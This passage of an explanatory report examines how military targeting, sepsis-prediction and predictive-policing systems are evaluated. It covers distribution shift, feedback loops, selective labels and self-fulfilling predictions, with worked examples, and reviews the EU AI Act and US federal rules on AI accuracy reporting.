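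These figures are now old, and more recent statements offer few numbers to replace them. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US intelligence agency that took over much of Maven, lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives it has helped military commands with, but gives no percentage. An official on such a programme told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay in processing images, had improved by 80% in a year. Faster processing is useful, but the detections can still be wrong. Manson said in 2026 that one algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

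The comparison with soldiers also needs care. According to Manson, Maven's team had no baseline for human accuracy and struggled to tell whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. The team argued that the comparison was unfair because software can search far more territory than people can and leave them to check what it finds. Suppose an area contains 1,000 tanks and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the images. They would see about 100 tanks and, at 84%, identify about 84. Software that examined every image at 60% would find 600. Whether that helps depends on how many false detections the analysts would have to sort through, which neither percentage measures.

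### Strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived

Who dies in a strike also depends on how commanders use a detection. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) therefore looks at reported deaths instead of detection scores. The analysis, by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's AI reached a base there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so the analysis covers all alleged strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts in the first three rows below.

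| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

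The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The share rose from about 9 of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (just over one in five), but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17, so chance alone could explain the increase.

Other changes could explain the larger number of strikes. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* quotes retired general Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations in Africa, as saying that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". It reports 14 US airstrikes in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The administration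 also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

The dates further complicate the comparison. The looser rules applied for about nine of the 24 months that count as "before". Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, so some of the "after" period may have involved no AI. A month-by-month count would help, because a rise that began in March 2017 would suggest that the new rules were the cause, rather than software that arrived nine months later.

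The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that US forces confirmed or that Airwars considered fairly well sourced. The Maven comparison has at least 104 deaths in only four years, so it probably includes less reliable reports. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that people may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States.

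Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Supporters of military AI have made claims that are just as hard to test. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who argued that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul would have lived if the military had deployed AI on its drone cameras sooner. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules.

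### The school in Minab

A system can also fail because the facts about a target have changed since someone recorded them. On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials, and that more than 100 of them were under 12.

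The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A target record made before the wall went up could have shown the school as part of the base, but the images don't show that the planners relied on such a record. US Central Command reportedly used AI to help choose targets that day, but the timing isn't evidence that AI helped choose the school.

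Whatever caused this strike, outdated records are a general problem for target lists. Suppose a list is entirely correct when analysts compile it, and each year 1% of the buildings on it change from military to civilian use. After ten years without checks, nearly 10% of the entries will be wrong. This changes the relation between inputs and outcome, since a building may look the same from above after its use changes.

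### Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals had a similar experience with version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier outside study of admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model catches 33, misses 67 and raises about 242 false alarms.

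Ostermayer and colleagues then tested version 1 in two emergency departments in Houston, using all 145,885 adult visits in 2023 and Epic's recommended threshold of 6. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. The researchers counted its successes in two ways.

| | Sepsis within six hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time in the hospital stay |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 550 | 2,253 |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |
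| Published sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| Share of all 5,433 sepsis cases | 10.1% | 41.5% |

The published 14.7% is a favorable figure because it leaves out 1,703 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, but not within the six-hour window. If those patients count as cases the model failed to predict in time, the model gave a timely alert for only about one in ten patients with sepsis. The model was still about 93% accurate overall by the six-hour count.

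Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. One likely reason is that version 1 used data on medication. Ostermayer and colleagues note that orders for antibiotics and cultures may affect the score. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can push the score over the threshold, and the alert then tells the doctor something the doctor already knows. A test that accepts an alert at any time in the stay would count this as a success. (Some of the delay had a simpler cause, since the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart.)

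A model that uses antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis is hard to move between hospitals. Suppose that 40% of patients who receive antibiotics at one hospital have sepsis. At another, doctors prescribe antibiotics more freely as a precaution, and only 15% of those patients have it. A model trained at the first hospital will overestimate the risk for these patients at the second, even if their recorded information is the same as that of patients at the first.

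The definition of sepsis also differed in Houston. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 criteria, while Epic had developed the model with a definition that relied on lactic acid levels in the blood. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in definition. Patients who had just arrived at an emergency department would also have had fewer test results than patients already on a ward.

Ostermayer and colleagues put more weight on the patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes. They suggest that racial differences between these patients and the ones Epic used probably affected the results. That is possible, but they compared only how often each group developed sepsis. To support their explanation, they would need to show that the model caught a smaller share of cases in some groups than in others.

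Version 2 performs better, although the best threshold still differs widely between sites.

### Testing for shift before approval

The most direct precaution is to test the system at places that had no part in its development. The number of places matters as well as the number of cases. The study of version 2 measured performance very precisely at four health systems, but for predicting performance at a fifth, its sample size is closer to four than to the number of cases. Results varied enough among the four that a fifth could easily be better or worse than their average.

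Evaluators should also report results separately for each condition that might matter, such as snow, night or a patient's age. The number of test cases needed grows quickly. By the confidence-interval formula, estimating an accuracy near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 384 independent cases. Six kinds of terrain in three kinds of weather make 18 combinations, which would require about 6,900 labelled images. If testers can't collect that many, an official can limit approval to the conditions they tested and require another test before anyone uses the system in others.

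A silent trial tests the system under the conditions the buyer will face. The hospital connects the system to its live records and stores the results, but staff don't see them. Researchers ran a silent trial of version 2 at Mass General Brigham and Tufts. This kind of trial can expose problems that a test on old records would miss, such as a blood result that reaches the software too late. It also prevents the alerts from changing treatment during the test. In Houston, by contrast, the alerts were live all year, so they may have prompted some of the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers used to define sepsis.

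A silent trial can't measure how staff respond to alerts, and one that runs only in summer won't include a winter flu epidemic. It may also have to run for a long time. A hospital that sees 100 patients a day, 1% of them critically ill, needs about 100 days to observe 100 true cases, or nearly three years if only 0.1% are critically ill.

### Monitoring after approval

Conditions can also change after a system passes its tests, so operators need to look for drift, a gradual distribution shift during use. The quickest way is to watch the inputs and outputs. A hospital can check each day whether its patients are getting older, more blood results are missing, or the model is raising more alerts than usual, all without knowing which patients really had sepsis.

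Watching a system's inputs and alerts can't show whether its answers are right. More alerts could mean that more patients are ill or that the software is malfunctioning. If doctors change how they prescribe antibiotics, an order can come to mean something different while the number of orders stays the same. To check the answers, someone has to compare them with reliable reference labels, which can be very slow when true cases are rare.

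Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from s₀ to s₁. The approximate number of true cases it needs is

n = {[1.96 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.84 × √(s₁(1 − s₁))] / (s₀ − s₁)}²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of noticing a real change. The waiting times below again assume 100 patients a day.

| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Time at a base rate of 1% | Time at 0.1% |
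|---|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | 36 | 36 days | About a year |
| From 80% to 70% | 137 | About 4.5 months | Nearly 4 years |

In the second row, the model would miss about 14 more patients than expected before the hospital had enough cases. That number is the same at both base rates, but at 0.1% the extra misses are spread over years, so staff are less likely to notice a pattern. Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results, although pooling may hide a problem that affects only one of them.

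These times also assume that the hospital eventually learns about every miss. To find misses that nobody has reported, it would have to check a random sample of the patients the model didn't flag. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented triage model leaves 9,620 of 10,000 patients unflagged, and 20 of those are critically ill. Reviewers would have to check about 480 records to find one miss.

Some errors are even harder to detect. Police rarely find out that a wanted person walked past a camera unrecognised. In war, an army may not know whom it has killed. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths from their actions in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimates 91 to 167. According to The Intercept, US Africa Command assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. Anyone who monitored targeting software using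 only the confirmed deaths would probably conclude that it made hardly any mistakes.

Even a confirmed death may be impossible to link to the software. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. American forces attacked more than 85 targets that night, and a senior official said that Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars asked about AI's role, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described. To monitor such a system, the military would have to record which AI outputs contributed to each strike and keep that record with the later findings about who died.

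## Feedback loops: when the system changes the data it is judged by

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data that people later use to train or judge it. Even complete records of what happened after each output can then mislead. For example, if software forecasts crime in an area and police patrol there, they will find crime, and the new records will make the forecast look right.

### Two districts with equal crime

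Suppose districts A and B each have 100 crimes a week. The police have ten patrol cars, and the officers in each car record five crimes a week wherever they patrol. No other crimes enter the records. For some historical reason, A starts with six cars and B with four. At the end of each week, the police move one car to the district with more recorded crime.

| Week | Cars in A | Cars in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | A's share of recorded crime | Surplus cars in A |
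|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 | 70% | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 5 |

A has only half the crime throughout, but by week 5 nobody is patrolling B. A manager who checked the forecasts against the records would still find that they matched, because the forecast is always that A will have more crime, and A's share of recorded crime rises from 60% to 100%. Patrols would also look as productive as ever, since every car still records five crimes a week.

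A less extreme rule would preserve the original mistake. If the police divided the cars in proportion to past records, officers in A's six cars would record 30 crimes and officers in B's four would record 20. A would still have 60% of the recorded crimes, so it would keep 60% of the cars.

The example leaves out two things that could weaken the loop. Patrols may deter crime, which would reduce the records from A, and victims in B may call the police even if no car is nearby. (The Plainfield hit rate didn't have this problem, because police there never followed the predictions.)

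### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the same process with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds one red ball for each crime recorded in A and one black for each crime recorded in B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

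When the two districts have equal crime, A's share of the balls settles in the long run, but not necessarily at 50%. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, A's share will probably end up between 50% and 70%. With 600 and 400, the likely range narrows to between 57% and 63%. So when the starting records are biased, having more of them makes A's share more likely to stay close to its biased starting value.

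If crime differs between the districts, the chance that the next new ball is black is

(black balls × B's discovery rate) / (red balls × A's discovery rate + black balls × B's discovery rate)

Suppose officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to neighborhood A and 11% of visits to neighborhood B. If patrols should be proportional to these rates, B should get 52.4% of them. Ensign and colleagues modeled a system that chooses each patrol's destination by drawing a ball from an urn, with black balls for B and white balls for A. The drawn ball goes back, and each discovered crime adds a ball of that neighborhood's color. When the urn holds equal numbers of each color, the next ball added is black 52.4% of the time, which matches the share B should get. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, B gets more visits as well as more discovered crimes per visit, and the chance that the next ball added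 is black rises to 54.8%. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%.

The loop can take a very long time to develop. If each district starts with 100 records, it would typically take about 14,000 more records for B's share to reach 60%, and trillions for it to reach 90%. The loop runs much faster if the gap in crime is larger or if the system discards old records, as predictive policing software usually does. In a simulation based on two Oakland neighbourhoods, where the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was sending nearly every patrol to the busier neighbourhood.

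Reports from victims weaken the loop. If these reports carry half the weight, and victims in both districts report crime at its true rate, B's share in the 10% and 11% example settles at 53.6%, slightly above the correct 52.4%, instead of at 100%.

The proposed correction is to discard some records of discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop each crime discovered in A from the training data with 90% probability, and each one discovered in B with 10% probability. They could instead keep every record and divide the number of discoveries by the number of patrols. In week 3 of the two-district example, this gives 40/8 in A and 10/2 in B, or five crimes per patrol in both, so the police would see that the districts were equal. By week 5 the correction no longer works, because there are no patrols in B to learn from. It also assumes that officers are equally good at discovering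 crime in both places.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known evidence of the problem is a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared Oakland police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, but the survey suggested drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

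Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm was inspired by models of earthquake aftershocks, and calculates the expected rate of crime in each small area as

expected rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

In the predictive policing model, each recorded crime raises the number of further crimes forecast nearby, and this increase fades with time. Police following these forecasts would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

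The simulated patrols hadn't yet changed the records, so that result doesn't involve a feedback loop. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas then grew over the year. The simulation shows how a loop would develop under that assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

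PredPol's defenders objected that the company doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that drug crime was chosen because health surveys offer an independent measure of it, and that any police records can be biased. The choice still matters a great deal. People who buy drugs rarely call the police, so drug crime records depend heavily on where officers look, which makes Oakland close to the worst case. Burglary victims, by contrast, have a reason to report the crime.

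Another objection is that the survey estimates place drug use at people's homes, but people also use drugs elsewhere. According to HRDAG, about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. The other incidents are harder to compare with a survey of users, since dealing may be concentrated in a few places. Some of the 200-fold gap could therefore reflect real differences in drug crime, though these seem unlikely to explain all of it.

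### The Los Angeles trials

The main field test of PredPol's method took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, had an algorithm and a human analyst each mark 20 squares, 150 metres wide, where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from cars. A random draw decided which map officers received that day. The maps looked the same, so officers didn't know who or what had made them. (Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board.)

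In one division, the researchers also scored each set of predictions on days when officers had the other map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes (46 of 986), compared with 2.1% for the analyst's. When officers patrolled the algorithm's squares, its score fell to 3.9% (38 of 981). Mohler and colleagues expected a fall, because patrols should prevent some of the predicted crimes. Successful policing would then make the forecasts look worse, the opposite of the Oakland loop. However, with so few crimes in the algorithm's squares, the fall could easily be due to chance.

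The main result was that patrols using the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. The researchers got this figure by comparing days when officers spent more time in the marked squares with days when they spent less. They randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the squares, which depended on when officers were free. Officers probably had less free time on days with a lot of crime, which would make patrols look effective even if they did nothing.

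Comparing the two maps avoids this problem. The difference in crime between them was small. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day. The trial was too short to detect a difference of a few per cent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant improvement over the analysts' patrols. But *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler), says the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

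That paper looked for racial bias in arrests during the trial. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of those arrested whichever map officers used. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's squares, but recorded crime was also higher there. In two divisions, arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' squares, and in the third they were lower.

These results offer some reassurance that the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. They can't show whether either map was fair, since the analysts also relied on police information. They also provide little evidence about a loop that builds up over years. The algorithm used the previous 365 days of records, including crimes recorded on the analysts' days, so any distortion would have carried over between the two conditions. A test of the loop would need to apply different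 rules in separate places, each with its own records, for long enough to see whether the forecasts diverge.

### What victims' reports can and can't fix

Brantingham and colleagues argue that the Oakland loop doesn't apply to most place-based systems, because those systems use crimes reported by the public. This argument has some support, since victims or witnesses account for around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene for only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). A burglary reported in an unpatrolled district would still lead the system to send patrols back there.

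Victims don't report crime equally everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents (*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, 2021). In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of crime in half a year, but only 13% of those victims had told the police. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them had reported it. Multiplying the two rates gives about 2.3 reported victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so Kennedy looks worse in police records even though a smaller share of its residents were victims.

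The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on the simulated reports and had it pick 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometre squares. It picked only about a fifth as many squares in Usaquén as it should have, and 26% too many in Kennedy. Patrols had no effect on the data in this simulation, so the bias came entirely from victims' reporting.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate made the number of hot spots more accurate, but the model still often placed them in the wrong squares within a district. Correcting that would take a separate survey of each square. Police could reasonably use victims' reports to avoid the feedback loop's worst effects, but they shouldn't treat the reports as a count of crime.

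### Predictive policing in 2026

Predictive policing has continued, although its best-known vendor was preparing to close in 2023. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* described it as one of the most debated and misunderstood policing strategies. American police are also turning to AI to draft reports and analyse evidence, according to Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026).

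The strength of the loop in practice is still unsettled. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates PredPol in Baltimore, but it treats recorded crimes as all crimes and leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. According to its limitations section, the direction of the bias could reverse over longer periods.

In September 2026, Techdirt discussed US Border Patrol units that use bank records to choose which drivers to stop. Their case is more like Oakland's than Los Angeles's, because nobody calls the police to report that a passing driver is carrying drugs. Officers find out only by stopping and searching the car. If the units judge their predictions by what those searches find, they will never learn whether the drivers they let pass were carrying drugs.

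### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. It affects court risk scores as well as searches. As with the Wisconsin judge's bail decisions, nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that defendants may also stay in jail because they can't pay bail, which has the same effect.

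Suppose a tool rates 1,000 defendants as high risk. Half of them made threats in court. The judge heard the threats, but the tool's data don't include them. The judge detains most of those who made threats and releases most of the others.

| | Released | Detained | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made no threats | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, would offend if released | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Made threats | 100 | 400 | 500 |
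| Of these, would offend if released | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Share who would offend if released | 28% | 52% | 40% |

Only the "Released" column would appear in real data. An evaluator would conclude that 28% of people with a high-risk rating offend, although the true figure is 40%. If the county then released all 1,000, it would expect 280 offenders and get 400. More cases would only make the evaluator more confident in the incorrect 28% figure.

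The bias would run in the opposite direction if the judge tended to detain people who were less dangerous. An evaluator who doesn't know what the judge saw can only set limits on the true share, which is 14% if none of the 500 detained people would have offended and 64% if all of them would have. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what the judge knew leads to misleading evaluations, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still offers only partial answers for such cases.

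Differences between judges can help evaluators test a tool. Suppose a court assigns cases almost at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while another releases 70. An evaluator can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 20 the tool rates riskiest, and compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. Everyone in the comparison was released, so their outcomes are known. Studies using this method found that algorithms could do better than some judges, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023).

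The method can't assess people whom even the lenient judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests using experts' consistent decisions to infer the missing outcomes. That may be sensible for obvious cases, but it would hide any mistake that all the experts share.

### When a correct alarm looks false

In medicine, an alarm can change the outcome it predicts. If a model correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents the deterioration, the records will show an alarm with no deterioration. An evaluator who knows only the prediction and the outcome will count the alarm as false.

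Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without an alert. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. When staff can see the alerts, they prevent 60 of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 20 |
| Flagged and did not deteriorate | 120 | 180 |
| Unflagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
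| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Headline error rate | 14% | 20% |
| Total who deteriorated | 100 | 40 |

Every measure of accuracy gets worse, even though 60 patients are better off. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off a model that was working well. Alerts can also make their own predictions look more accurate than they were, as the live sepsis alerts in Houston may have done.

An evaluator can't assume that a low score hides a benefit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a poor result in an early outside test of Epic's sepsis model might partly reflect helpful alerts. But version 1 of the model also performed poorly when researchers later ran it silently at four health systems, so helpful alerts are unlikely to be the main explanation.

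### A harmful model that stays accurate

The main result in that paper is more worrying, because it shows that a model can harm patients and become more accurate as a result. In Van Amsterdam and colleagues' example, a hospital wants to spare more dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

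These invented figures show what could happen to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. The model predicts that the first group will survive and the second will not. Radiotherapy is assumed not to affect survival in the first group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, alive at six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
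| Deaths | 90 | 110 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Headline error rate | 35% | 25% |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths among patients the model had predicted would die, which raises the model's AUROC and lowers its error rate. A hospital that looked only at these two figures would think the model was a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen with ordinary treatments and without extreme effects. Their proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and it doesn't show how often real hospitals harm patients this way. But it does mean that evaluators can't interpret a change in AUROC unless they know who received treatment before. If nobody did, and the hospital now treats high-risk patients, a lower AUROC can be a sign of benefit. If everybody did, and the hospital now withholds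 treatment from patients with poor prospects, a higher AUROC can be a sign of harm.

Checking calibration gives a better warning. The model in the example had predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did under the new policy. The paper also proves that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it hasn't improved treatment. Either the same patients still receive the treatment, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose decisions changed. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, but a harmful one will too, so the hospital also has to find out whether patients are doing better.

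### Ways to break the loop

One solution is to make some decisions at random. A police force could send one patrol in ten to a randomly chosen place and compare how often those patrols discover a crime in each district. If officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 20% of visits to another, the force would need about 200 random visits to each to detect the difference. Telling 10% from 11% would take nearly 15,000 visits to each, but a gap that small hardly matters when deciding where to send patrols. Random patrols also take time that officers could have spent where they expected more crime.

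Random searches of people are harder to justify. If 1% of unflagged drivers carry drugs, searching 1,000 of them would find about ten carriers and subject about 990 innocent people to a search. Releasing defendants at random would put the public at risk, so researchers instead compare judges who already release defendants at different rates. In hospitals, randomly checking unflagged patients' records does little harm, but it takes staff time and raises privacy concerns.

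Another option is to hold some areas or patients out of the system. The Los Angeles researchers did something similar when they scored predictions that officers hadn't seen. Like a silent trial in a hospital, this can't show whether using the system helps. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model, then compares outcomes for all patients of clinicians with and without access. Randomising clinicians also prevents doctors from applying what they learned from the model to patients in the comparison group.

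The ethical objection is that patients in the comparison group may miss a helpful alert. This risk is easier to accept when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help, and a trial can stop early if the answer becomes clear. The trial may also need many patients. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. A hospital that can't withhold alerts from patients at obvious risk could randomise only those near the threshold, but it would learn little about how the alerts affect anyone else. Trials of policing face a similar limit. Mohler and colleagues considered it impractical and unethical to remove policing altogether, so they compared the algorithm with existing patrols.

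Officials can also collect outcome data from a source the system doesn't influence. Surveyors can ask residents about crimes they never reported, and a death register will record a death whether or not a model raised an alarm. The drawbacks are cost and lack of detail. The Bogotá survey reached about 500 people per district, far too few to check individual squares, and the US crime survey covers around 95,000 households but has no published results for individual neighbourhoods. In war, a separate team could assess who died in each strike, the kind of check that the Israeli army reportedly dropped for junior militants.

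Independent records solve only part of the problem. They can show that B has as much crime as A, or that more patients are dying than before. But if the system has changed who gets treated, even a perfect death register can't show what would have happened without the system, so the hospital still needs a comparison group.

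## What laws and reporting standards now require

Lawmakers have mostly required developers to measure accuracy but let them choose the measure, so a single overall figure could satisfy several rules. Few rules require hospitals or police forces to compare results with and without an AI system, and hardly any specify which error rates an official must see before approving one. The most detailed binding law won't apply to systems for policing or triage until December 2027.

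### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools, emergency triage systems and AI in medical devices. Under Article 15, the provider (usually the developer) must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include any known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people.

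Neither article names a metric. A provider that reported 99% accuracy for a triage system would arguably have declared both a level and a metric, even if the system never raised an alarm. Other parts of the Act make such a figure harder to defend. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and the technical documentation must explain why those metrics suit the system and state the system's accuracy for the relevant groups.

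The buyer has no right to that documentation, which the provider keeps for regulators. For most police and triage systems, the provider assesses its own compliance. Before a public hospital or police force first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. That assessment must describe who might be harmed but need not include an error rate.

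None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The standards are the most likely place to specify which metrics a provider must use, so their delay also leaves that question open.

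Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that was the deadline for public-sector systems already on the market when the duties began. Software that a police force buys before December 2027 may therefore not have to comply until 2030.

One change in the Omnibus should make error rates for different groups easier to measure. A hospital can't compare error rates by ethnicity unless it knows its patients' ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use this data to detect bias under strict conditions. The EU has now extended this permission to organisations that use the systems, but only where strictly necessary.

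The EU AI Act covers developers outside the EU if they sell there, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Software used only to produce an army's target list is therefore exempt, but it would come under the Act if a police force adopted it.

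### Federal agencies in the United States

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Forecasting crime, identifying suspects and diagnosing patients all count as high-impact unless an agency explains in writing why a particular use does not. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

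Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can send test cases to the system and study the outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with its existing process and covers data quality, effects on civil rights and dates for reassessment. A reviewer from the same agency who didn't help develop the system comments on the assessment. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and must sign.

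The memorandum gives the person who authorizes the system more evidence than the AI Act does, but it doesn't specify any error measure. Agencies can support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so one accuracy figure would be enough, and an agency might not need any figure.

Agencies can also avoid the requirements in several ways:

- The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.
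- Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.
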